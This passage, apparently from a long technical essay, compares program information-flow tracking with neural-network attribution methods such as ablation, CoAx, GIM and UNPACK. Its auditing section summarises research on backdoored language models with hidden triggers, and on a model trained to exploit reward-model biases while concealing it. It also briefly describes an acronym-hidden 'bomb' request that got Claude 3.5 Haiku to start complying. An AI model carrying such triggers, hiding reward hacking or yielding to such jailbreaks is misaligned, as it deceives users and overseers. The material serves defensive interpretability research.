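alarm := false
if door_open then alarm := true
send alarm
```

If the door is shut, the program skips the assignment on the second line and sends "false". Anyone who receives that value learns that the door is shut, even though the program wrote nothing inside the branch that a tracker could label.

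How much an omission reveals depends on how many conditions could have led to it. Hough and Bell argue that an assignment is strongly related to a condition if only that condition can cause it, and more weakly related if many conditions can. In their listing, q becomes 1 only if y is 8, so a 1 reveals the exact value of y, while a 0 rules out only one number. The alarm's two outcomes are equally informative because the door has only two states. Omissions often reveal little, more like the 0 than the alarm. This may be one reason why Staicu and colleagues found no further security problems when they followed branches that programs didn't take.

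### A unit that is off

A neural network can have a default too. Consider a toy assistant that refuses to answer questions about people unless it recognizes the name. Let k be 1 for a familiar name and 0 for an unfamiliar one, and let

r = ReLU(1 − 2k)

refusal score = 4r

answer score = 3

The assistant does whichever has the higher score.

| | Unfamiliar name (k = 0) | Familiar name (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
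| Total before ReLU | 1 | −1 |
| r | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal score | 4 | 0 |
| Answer score | 3 | 3 |
| Result | refuses | answers |

With a familiar name, the assistant answers because r is off. But r then contributes nothing to either score, and because ReLU is flat below its threshold, the slope of both scores with respect to k is zero. Gradient times input therefore gives k no credit and gives all the credit for the answer to whatever produced the 3, which is the same for both names. Ablating r also changes nothing, because r is already 0.

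Ablating k does reveal its influence, because r then turns on and the assistant refuses. Integrated gradients also works if the baseline is k = 0. The answer's lead over the refusal rises from −1 to 3 along the path, so k's attribution is 4. Both methods work because they compare the familiar name with an unfamiliar one. In a large model, an analyst has to think of the right comparison among a vast number of possible ones.

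### Known and unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a more complicated version of this default. When asked to name Michael Jordan's sport in one word, it answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologizes and says it can't find a definitive record of such a person. But given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without any chat formatting, it guesses "Pickleball". Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for what stops Haiku from guessing when it acts as an assistant.

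They found a group of "can't answer" features that promote the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. In the Jordan prompt, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features until they are inactive or only weakly active. As a program, this would be:

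```
decline := true
if the name is known then decline := false
```

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku decline. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

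An attribution graph doesn't show this mechanism by default because it includes only active features. The graph for "Basketball" can show how "Jordan" and "sport" led to that word, and the edges into each feature will add up exactly. But an inactive "can't answer" feature has no node, so the graph lacks the negative edges that kept it inactive. An analyst could learn why Haiku chose basketball over other sports, but not why it answered at all.

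This omission matters most when the model hallucinates. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one. The wrong title was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for work on the same subject, and active features could explain it. The mistake was guessing instead of declining. The "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt, perhaps because the name was familiar but his papers were not. Strongly inhibiting these features made the "can't answer" features more active, and Haiku eventually declined.

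### Searching for features that might have been active

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to scale. About a hundred of their transcoder's features are active at each token position, out of as many as 30 million in the version for Haiku. An analyst who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. But attribution graphs are appealing partly because an analyst can explore them without starting from a hypothesis.

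The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts and looking only at features active in at least one of them. This cuts the search from millions of features to a manageable number, but the analyst has to choose a second prompt that takes the other path. If the researchers had compared Jordan with another famous athlete, the "can't answer" features would probably have been suppressed in both prompts, and the comparison would not have revealed them.

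In another case, the researchers wanted to know why Haiku didn't refuse a request sooner. A user had hidden the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and started to comply, then refused in the next sentence. The graphs for the first few words after "BOMB" showed copying and grammar. They showed no strong path towards a refusal and didn't explain why it was missing. Comparing these graphs with earlier ones led the researchers to hypothesize that Haiku had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. They tested this by strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word, which could make Haiku refuse immediately, but only if they let attention patterns change.

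Freezing attention also gave a misleading result about what had delayed the refusal. Features that respond to the start of a new sentence helped Haiku switch from complying to refusing. When the researchers turned these features off and let attention respond, Haiku went on complying, but with attention held fixed, it mostly refused outright.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching without paired prompts by ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from turning on. In the toy assistant, ablating k would turn r on. A 20-token prompt with a hundred active features per token would require about 2,000 ablations.

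But the search would miss an inactive feature that two others suppress independently. Suppose r = ReLU(1 − 2k − 2m), where m is a second sign that the answer is known. When k and m are both 1, the input to the ReLU is −3. Ablating either one raises it only to −1, so r stays off unless both are ablated. Haiku has both "known entity" and "known answer" features, so this is plausible. Testing every pair among 2,000 active features would take about 2 million ablations.

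Another option is to examine the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on any prompt. These include many meaningless connections. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filtering them out by keeping only pairs of features that are often active together would also discard important inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

### Heads that matter only after others fail

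Ablation can send a model down a path it wouldn't otherwise take. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text and found that later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, this self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

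Self-repair occurred on ordinary text in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of the removed head's contribution. Normalization may account for about 30 percent of self-repair, because removing a head's contribution tends to lower the divisor it uses.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, in the same Mary-and-John task that Franco and colleagues traced. Three heads called name movers do most of the copying. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. The table shows how much each group directly adds to the correct name's logit lead over the other name. Other parts of the model contribute too, so the rows don't add up to the actual lead.

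| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| All other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual lead | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Ablating only the name movers lowers the lead by just 0.28, so an analyst who ran only that test would conclude that they barely mattered. Testing each backup in the intact model would also show little effect. But ablating all 11 heads together lowers the lead by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

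Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, a method published in July 2026, measures a head's importance after others have failed. It takes a set of primary heads as given, here the name movers, and then

1. ablates each remaining head in the intact model and measures how much the predictions change,
2. ablates the primary heads together,
3. ablates each remaining head again in this damaged model and measures the further change, and
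4. subtracts the first effect from the second.

A head gets a high score if it matters more once the primary heads are removed. Scoring the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small takes a few seconds on one GPU. The next table compares rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

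| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 0.650 |
| A corrected version of attribution patching in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| CoAx, the difference between the two ablation effects | 0.941 |

The best attribution score in the intact model is 0.815 in the paper's abstract but 0.665 in its detailed results. CoAx scores well above both. The two versions of attribution patching reach 0.911 and 0.938 when they are also used to compare the model's two states, so most of CoAx's advantage comes from that comparison. Holding the normalization divisors fixed raises CoAx's score to 0.983, so the backups' growing importance isn't just a side effect of normalization.

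### Why a perfect backup looks irrelevant

The case for testing heads after a failure rests on a short proof. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after an analyst removes them, and let b be the activation of a backup head, which is 1 unless the analyst ablates it. Suppose the output is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × b

This is the formula for an if-converted branch, with the primary heads as the condition. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. The slope with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0, and ablating the backup doesn't change the output. Another head that also has an activation of 1 but no connection to the output would have the same slope and ablation effect as the backup, so any score calculated only from activation, slope and ablation effect must rank the two heads equally.

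Once the primary heads are removed, q is 0 and the output equals b. Ablating the backup then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the unconnected head still doesn't change it. The intact model's record of either head doesn't contain the evidence that distinguishes the two heads.

The proof covers only scores computed from each head separately. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by how closely the size of their outputs tracks that of the name movers' outputs reaches 0.93 without ablating anything. Real backups are also not perfectly dormant. The eight in GPT-2 small contribute something in the intact model, which gives other methods a chance to find them.

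CoAx depends heavily on starting with the right primary heads. When it started with wrong sets of three heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the model's predictions and performance, ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing. Adding one unrelated head to the correct set lowered ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Even with the correct set, CoAx ranked only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads.

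The evidence is weaker outside this circuit, since no other model has a documented list of backups. In a test on four groups of primary heads, CoAx scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to the repair. The researchers also ablated the main induction heads in eight other models, along with ten more heads chosen by CoAx. In every model, this did more damage than choosing the ten extra heads at random, but choosing them with the corrected version of attribution patching worked about as well on average.

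### Auditing a model for a hidden trigger

An auditor often needs to know what would make a model misbehave, and explaining its good behaviour on one prompt may not reveal this. Suppose someone has trained a model with a backdoor, so that it misbehaves whenever a rare phrase appears. If the units that detect the phrase are off on ordinary prompts, they contribute nothing and have zero slope, like r in the toy assistant. An auditor could check how far each of a huge number of inactive units is from its threshold, but still wouldn't know which phrase would activate them.

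*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a classifier and the trigger word "entirely". On a clean sentence, a method based on integrated gradients gives most of the credit to "brilliant", a word that carries the sentence's meaning. When the researchers insert "entirely", most of the credit moves to that word. Both explanations may be accurate, but the first gives no sign that a trigger exists.

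Researchers who studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, already knew its triggers. The developers had planted harmless Latin phrases in the training data that make the models continue English text in French or German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, and the signal then passes through the middle layers in directions that don't resemble French. In those middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognize the text's language still identify it as English. An auditor who searched there for signs of French would therefore miss a trigger that was already active.

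In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features involved. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of training text to rule out features that simply respond to French or to requests for it. They then tested the remaining candidates by ablating them in triggered prompts and activating them in prompts without the trigger.

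Features that detected the trigger often had no control over the response. Many features in attention and MLP outputs responded reliably to the trigger, but ablating them rarely prevented the switch and activating them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream gave better control, at least for French. With the study's main type of autoencoder, trained on the models' usual mix of text, the best detectors for French and German at layer 15 of the larger model both scored 0.946, where 1 is perfect. Activating a feature from these autoencoders made up to 95 percent of untriggered prompts continue in French, but at most 7 percent continue in German. The best detection and control scores could come from different autoencoders. The researchers suggest German was harder to induce because it made up less than 1 percent of the models' training text.

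An auditor can also look for the training examples that caused a behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests this on a backdoor that requires both a trigger and a certain kind of prompt. One method, TracIn, uses gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed. It identified the responsible examples much better when the researchers measured contributions to the answer's logit (a score of 0.872 out of 1) than to the model's overall loss (0.481). Removing the top-ranked 10 percent of examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9 to about 5 percent. The researchers conclude that the measured behaviour must capture the whole condition, which is hard for an auditor who doesn't know the condition.

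These studies show that researchers who already know a backdoor's trigger can locate parts of the backdoor or the data behind it. They do not settle whether attribution on ordinary prompts can uncover an unknown trigger.

Some hidden behaviours are easier to find because the relevant features are active even without a rare trigger. Anthropic's researchers studied a model that colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores responses during training) and not to disclose this. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without chat formatting. One of the biases favoured ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the model's chance of adding such a verse from about 48 percent to about 12 percent in one prompt. The researchers knew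 which biases to look for, but the features were active in ordinary conversations, where an attribution graph could include them.

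## Can gates be put back into attribution without implicating everything?

Program analysts have tried following every branch, but the results were often useless. One tool attributed a failure to almost every configuration setting, and another, Penumbra, marked nearly all of 15 million inputs as relevant. When Hough and Bell tried Penumbra, they also got impractically large sets of inputs.

Both tools applied the standard tracking rules correctly, but those rules flag many influences too weak to help anyone find an error. The same would happen in a neural network, so an analyst who puts gates back into attribution also needs a way to tell which gates matter.

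### Following fewer branches

Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2010), in *Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses*, proposed following a branch only if its outcome reveals the exact value behind it. Compare these two lines:

```
if secret == 1000 then output := 1
if secret > 1000 then output := 1
```

If the first line sets the output to 1, the secret must be 1000, but if the second line does, the secret could be any number above 1000. The rule gives the output the secret's label only in the first case.

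Formally, a statement is strictly control dependent on a comparison of e₁ with e₂ if the comparison guards the statement, the statement's execution implies that e₁ = e₂ + c for some constant c known at compile time, and no closer comparison meets both conditions. Most strict dependences come from equality tests, but inequalities can also produce them:

```
if a < 10 then
    a := a - 1
    if a > 7 then b := 0
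```

If a is a whole number, the program reaches `b := 0` only when a starts at 9, so this dependence is strict too. The dependence on the test of a loop that counts up by one is also strict, because the counter's final value equals the limit. In the 11 programs that Bao and colleagues analysed, 9 to 20 percent of branches were strict.

One of these programs plays chess and reads the starting position from a line of text. The researchers traced which characters had put a pawn on a certain square. Tracing data flow alone found no characters, because the program looks up each piece in a table and copies constants. Following every branch identified the whole line. Following only strict branches identified three characters, "/2p", which start a new row, skip two squares and place a pawn.

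They then compared the three policies on eight programs:

| What the tracker follows | Share of reported inputs that are wrong | Share of relevant inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | 1.2% | 75.1% |
| Data flow and strict branches | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Data flow and all branches | 44.8% | 0.0% |

Strict tracking also slowed the programs less, by 76 percent compared with 294 percent for tracking all branches. But the definition of "relevant" favours the rule, because Bao and colleagues counted an input as relevant only if every possible change to it altered or removed the output. That standard makes `secret > 1000` irrelevant almost by definition. They acknowledge that the error rates would be different under a looser standard that required only a single such change.

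The rule can miss a leak in login code. If a program tests whether a guess equals the stored password, a success reveals the password, so the rule labels the reply. A failure eliminates only one guess, so the rule leaves that reply unlabeled. King and colleagues' checker would flag both replies, since an attacker learns something from either.

*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) takes the opposite approach and starts from the missing labels. It looks for "culprit" branches, the ones a tracker must follow to avoid under-tainting. According to Hough and Bell, it uses symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that lead down a given path, to find paths that only one input value can reach.

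Hough and Bell argue that even a perfect choice of branches can cause over-tainting, because each branch may affect too much of the program. In their text-copying method, only the plus sign's branch needs tracking, but its standard scope extends to the end of the method and labels every later letter. Their system, Conflux, would limit the scope to the block that writes the space. It also uses a rule of thumb to reduce over-tainting from loops. On a benchmark they built from popular Java programs, Conflux had the highest F1 score on 43 of 48 tests. The F1 score combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are reported.

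### Why two equal values give a zero slope

Differentiating the gate in an attention head can still show no influence, even at positions that get a lot of attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call the cause "attention self-repair" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, a later version of the *GIM* paper.

The slope of a head's output with respect to one position's score is that position's attention weight, aⱼ, times the gap between its value, vⱼ, and the output. The output is the average of all the values vₖ, weighted by aₖ, so the slope can also be written as

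slope of the output with respect to score j = aⱼ × Σ aₖ (vⱼ − vₖ)

where the sum runs over the other positions.

Now suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Raising the first score by a small amount ds adds 0.25 ds to the first weight and takes 0.25 ds from the second. Both values are 1, so the output doesn't change. The output's slope with respect to the second score is zero for the same reason, and its slope with respect to the third is zero because the third weight is zero. But lowering both of the first two scores far enough would shift the weight to the third position and reduce the output from 1 to 0.

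Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Either shot would be fatal, so the prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, and testing the soldiers one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither caused the death.

Among the most influential 1 percent of attention weights, every input tested had groups of positions with nearly equal effects on the output. The average number of groups per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset.

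### What GIM changes

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) changes three parts of only the model's backward pass. The new change is a higher softmax temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly before GIM calculates the slope. Positions with different values then have enough weight to keep the slope from cancelling. This works only because a softmax weight is never exactly zero.

In the earlier example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the slope for each high score is 0.0017 at the usual temperature of 1. At GIM's temperature of 2, the weights become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the formula gives a slope of 0.019. The next table uses these slopes to predict what happens when high scores fall to −5.

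| Calculation | One high score falls | Both high scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| True change | −0.003 | −0.98 |

The higher temperature makes the prediction much more accurate when both scores fall, but much less accurate when only one does. Edin and colleagues intend this, because they want to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. In real models too, they found that the adjusted gradient approximated joint effects better than the ordinary one. But they concede that GIM naively treats every change as affecting all the interacting scores. Conditional co-ablation tests for joint effects by removing heads, whereas GIM estimates them in a single backward pass.

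The second change is to freeze the normalization divisor, so that GIM credits a component with its contribution before any rescaling.

GIM also applies the half rule to the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two factors in a gated MLP. If an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would remove 180, but gradient times input gives 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180.

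Halving underestimates the effect of a component that feeds only one factor. If a component supplies the entire query but none of the key, removing it still causes a drop of 180, but the halved gradient predicts a drop of 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that halving improved the results anyway.

### GIM on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a track for circuit localization. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them that accounts for how a model performs a task. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and science questions.

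They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates a connection's importance by multiplying the change in the source's output by the gradient at the target's input. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. The main score measures how well circuits of different sizes perform the task relative to the whole model.

| Method | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 |
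| EAP | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

GIM came first in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and model. The exception was the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, where patching each connection separately scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. These results are for the public test set, while the benchmark's online leaderboard uses a private one.

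A score above 1 means that a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if it leaves out components that make wrong answers more likely. A high score therefore doesn't show that the circuit behaves like the model. The benchmark measures that with another score, based on the distance between the circuit's performance and the model's, and GIM did about as well as EAP-IG on it. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, since only the main score depends on the sign of an attribution.

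### Other ways to restore a gate

Two of the other repairs deal with saturation. Kramár and colleagues' AtP\* (2024), an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the softmax after replacing a query or key, then multiplies the change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the earlier example with values of 1 and 0, this gives the correct drop of 0.999 when the first score falls from 8 to −8. But AtP\* still tests one query or key at a time. In the example with two equal values, it correctly predicts a drop of 0.003 for either score, but adding the two predictions gives 0.007 instead of the correct 0.98.

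*EAP-GP* (2025) still uses gradients but calculates them at different points. Much of the straight path used by integrated gradients may lie where a gate's output barely changes. For example, if a gate's input score falls from 20 to −20, an analyst who takes four evenly spaced gradients, at 15, 5, −5 and −15, would predict a change of 0.13 in the gate's output, when the true change is almost 1.

EAP-GP chooses each step of the path using the difference between the gradients for the original and altered inputs, to avoid saturated regions. On six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, it improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7 percent over earlier methods. It also recovered manually identified circuits about as well as those methods, or better.

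A third repair applies to units that are off. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) replace ReLU's hard gate, in the backward pass only, with Φ(z/0.6), where z is the unit's total and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function used in GELU. The softened gate approximates how often the unit would be on for similar inputs. A unit with a total of −0.3 gets a backward gate of 0.31 instead of 0, so some credit can pass through it.

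However, softening the gate recovers only units near their thresholds. In the earlier neuron that passes v only if c is 1, the total was −7 when c was 0. The softened gate is practically zero there, so c still gets no credit. The method also doesn't differentiate through activation gates, normalization or softmax. It treats the gate as a constant, so it changes the size of the value term without adding a gate term.

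This method did better than ordinary gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons, which covered three image classifiers, several explanation procedures and five measures of quality. It did worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. In the two ReLU networks it did better in 33 of 40 comparisons. The softening must be responsible for that improvement, because without it the method would be identical to the gradient in those networks. The researchers haven't tested the method on language models.

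Attribution methods can also pass credit through a gate without using a slope. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes UNPACK, which first divides an attention head's credit among the positions it read. It then divides each position's share among earlier components in proportion to what they added to the attention score. If two components added 6 and 2 to a score of 8, they get three quarters and one quarter of that position's credit, even if the softmax is saturated. UNPACK treats MLP neurons similarly, passing credit to whatever contributed to their totals.

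On 100 prompts for the Mary-and-John task, UNPACK gave the most credit to the correct name in 97 percent of cases in GPT-2 small. It also recovered three known connections between groups of heads, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values.

But a rule like this can over-taint slightly, by crediting a gate that doesn't matter. After the first step back from the output, the basic version of UNPACK divides credit by attention weight alone. If two positions had the same value, no change in their scores could affect the head's output, but UNPACK would still pass credit to the components that produced the scores.

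### Evidence for leaving gates frozen

GIM's success might look like evidence for putting gates back, but much of it comes from freezing one. Edin and colleagues also used GIM to attribute answers to words in the input, and removed each of its three changes in turn. They scored the results on two measures. Comprehensiveness is higher if deleting the top-ranked words changes the prediction a lot, and sufficiency is lower if keeping only those words preserves it. Averaged over their five models and six datasets, the results were:

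| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature, the only change that strengthens a gate's influence, made little difference. Freezing normalization and halving products mattered far more. Edin and colleagues ran this comparison on words because it took less computation, and they expect the improvements to carry over to circuits. The version without the higher temperature still differentiates the softmax, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if attention weights were treated as constants.

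A study by You et al. comes closer to that question. They compared CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, with AttnLRP, which passes credit through the softmax. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They masked each word in turn to measure how much the prediction changed (the leave-one-out effect), then correlated these changes with the words' credit.

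| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Deletion score, AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Deletion score, CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Deletion score, leave-one-out effects themselves | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP predicted leave-one-out effects much better on SST and about equally well on IMDB. The improvement came mostly from freezing attention in the middle and later layers, even though masking a word changes the attention weights and leave-one-out effects therefore include the influence of gates. You et al. attribute this to the slope of softmax, which describes only small changes. Masking a word is a large change, so a poor estimate of the gate's influence can do more harm than ignoring that influence.

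Neither method captures all of that influence. Suppose an attention head has two positions with values of 1 and 0 and scores of 2 and 0, so its output is 0.88. Masking the second position gives all the weight to the first and raises the output to 1. CP-LRP gives the second position no credit because its value is 0, and AttnLRP gives it none because its score is 0. CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 on SST is also far from perfect, so its advantage over AttnLRP doesn't prove that gates can safely stay frozen.

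Satkiewicz and colleagues' results on an image transformer provide some support for freezing. They didn't soften any gates in that model, so their method differed from the gradient mainly in treating gates and normalization as constants. It did better than the gradient in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in five.

### Different tests favour different methods

On SST, AttnLRP gets a better deletion score than CP-LRP, even though CP-LRP predicts leave-one-out effects much better. You et al. computed the deletion score by removing words cumulatively, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and taking the difference between the two results. On IMDB, ranking words by their actual leave-one-out effects did far worse than either LRP method, so the effect of removing one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

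Redundancy can explain the difference. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", masking either word may barely change the prediction because the other remains. Leave-one-out then gives both words low scores, so a method that credits both appears wrong, although it would appear right if the test removed both words together.

The example with scores of 5, 5 and 0 shows the same reversal inside one head. Of the table's three predictions, freezing the weights is closest if only one of the 5s falls, but the gradient at the higher temperature is closest if both fall. Bao and colleagues' definition of a relevant input also has this problem, because they changed one input at a time. If either of two inputs is enough to produce an output, neither counts as relevant.

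The right test depends on what the analyst plans to do. An analyst who wants to know whether editing one word would change an answer needs leave-one-out effects. Finding all the parts of a model that support a dangerous capability requires joint effects, because the capability could survive the removal of any single part.

### How much there is to trace

Restoring attention gates can make an explanation much larger, because an attention score has a term for every pairing of query and key features. A single score has 10,000 terms when each position has 100 active features, and 40,000 when each has 200. In a 20-token prompt, a head can compare 210 pairs of positions, so at 100 features per position each head has 2.1 million terms.

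Chen and colleagues avoid this growth by holding the query fixed. The score is then a plain sum over what earlier components wrote at the key position, so it has 100 terms instead of 10,000. But the query gets no credit, even though it may contain half of the condition. Another version of UNPACK traces queries, keys and values and gives each a third of the credit, again by convention.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how quickly a full explanation grows in a model with the same design as GPT-2 small. On average, 53 components, each an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head, accounted for 90 percent of a prediction's logit. Oskin then found the components that accounted for 90 percent of the input to each MLP neuron in that set, and repeated this until there was nothing left to trace. The resulting graph had 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the model. In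 12 models trained by other people, the full graph was 12 to 60 times as large as the initial set.

These graphs are small partly because Oskin measures the 90 percent against what is left after positive and negative contributions largely cancel. If it is measured against the total of all contributions regardless of sign, a single prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components. An analyst can thus implicate dozens of components or a large part of the model from the same measurements, depending on which total they use. But the smaller count leaves out most of the components that push against the prediction, possibly including some that nearly changed the answer.

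The graph can also be much smaller without losing its most important parts. Oskin kept only the strongest connections, which left 56 components. Removing those components still changed the prediction 95 percent of the time.

But tracing the extra components didn't identify a set that could produce the prediction by itself. When Oskin kept only the full graph and replaced everything else, the model made the same prediction in 60 percent of 150 cases. Keeping the same number of components, chosen by their direct contributions to the logit, preserved the prediction in 65 percent. The gap was wider in GPT-2, where the full graph preserved 65 percent of predictions and the components chosen by direct contribution preserved 87 percent.

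This result applies mainly to MLP gates. Oskin didn't trace what attention channels read or why, although attention made up between a third and three fifths of the full graphs. A graph that explained every attention score would be even larger and might preserve predictions better.

### Is there an equality test for gates?

Bao and colleagues' rule is attractive because it selects branches by a general principle instead of an arbitrary cutoff, but a direct translation to networks would keep many of the wrong gates. The translated rule would keep a gate if every change to its input changes its output. A half-open GELU or softmax gate responds to every small change, so the rule would keep it even if its effect on the answer were tiny. Saturated gates most resemble branches, but the rule would discard them because many different inputs leave them fully open, just as many different secrets satisfy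 `secret > 1000`.

The banana question shows why that would be a mistake. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", a reader can tell that the colour is plausible for a banana but not which colour it was. Under Bao and colleagues' rule, this would be a loose dependence that a tracker should ignore, even though the colour determines the whole answer.

For a network, it makes more sense to keep a gate if switching it would change the output substantially. The formula for an if-converted branch, y = p × a + (1 − p) × b, gives an exact measure of this. If p changes by Δp while a and b stay the same, the output changes by

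(a − b) × Δp

An analyst can ignore the gate if the change in its setting between the two situations being compared, Δp, is near zero, or if the alternatives are nearly equal. Unlike a slope, this measure doesn't vanish when the gate is saturated. A dense network computes both alternatives anyway, so the extra computation is mostly the second run needed to find Δp.

This is close to what AtP\* does for queries and keys. ACC++, the circuit-tracing method by Franco and colleagues, also recomputes the softmax as it removes signals. But such rules are less principled than the equality test because the analyst has to choose the second situation, and a gate that determines the result of one comparison may be irrelevant to another. The cutoff for a "substantial" change is also arbitrary.

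The rule would also discard redundant gates. If either of two gates is enough to produce an answer, switching only one of them has no effect. Testing gates in pairs would detect this, but 1,000 gates form about 500,000 pairs, and redundant groups can be larger than two. GIM's higher temperature is a substitute that takes less computation, but it exaggerates the importance of gates that act alone.

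The other remedies from program analysis may transfer more easily. Conflux limits how far a branch's influence extends, and Kamath and colleagues similarly explain attention scores only for heads that carried an important connection. This keeps the number of feature pairs manageable, but it may miss a head that mattered because it did not attend.

Following the approach in DTA++, an analyst could start with every gate frozen and restore only those that cause errors. The analyst would use the frozen explanation to predict the results of several interventions, run them on the real model, and look for the responsible gates wherever a prediction was wrong. For the banana question, changing "yellow" to "red" would show that freezing the attention weights causes an error. The analyst would have only a few gates to explain, but would miss any that the chosen interventions didn't switch.
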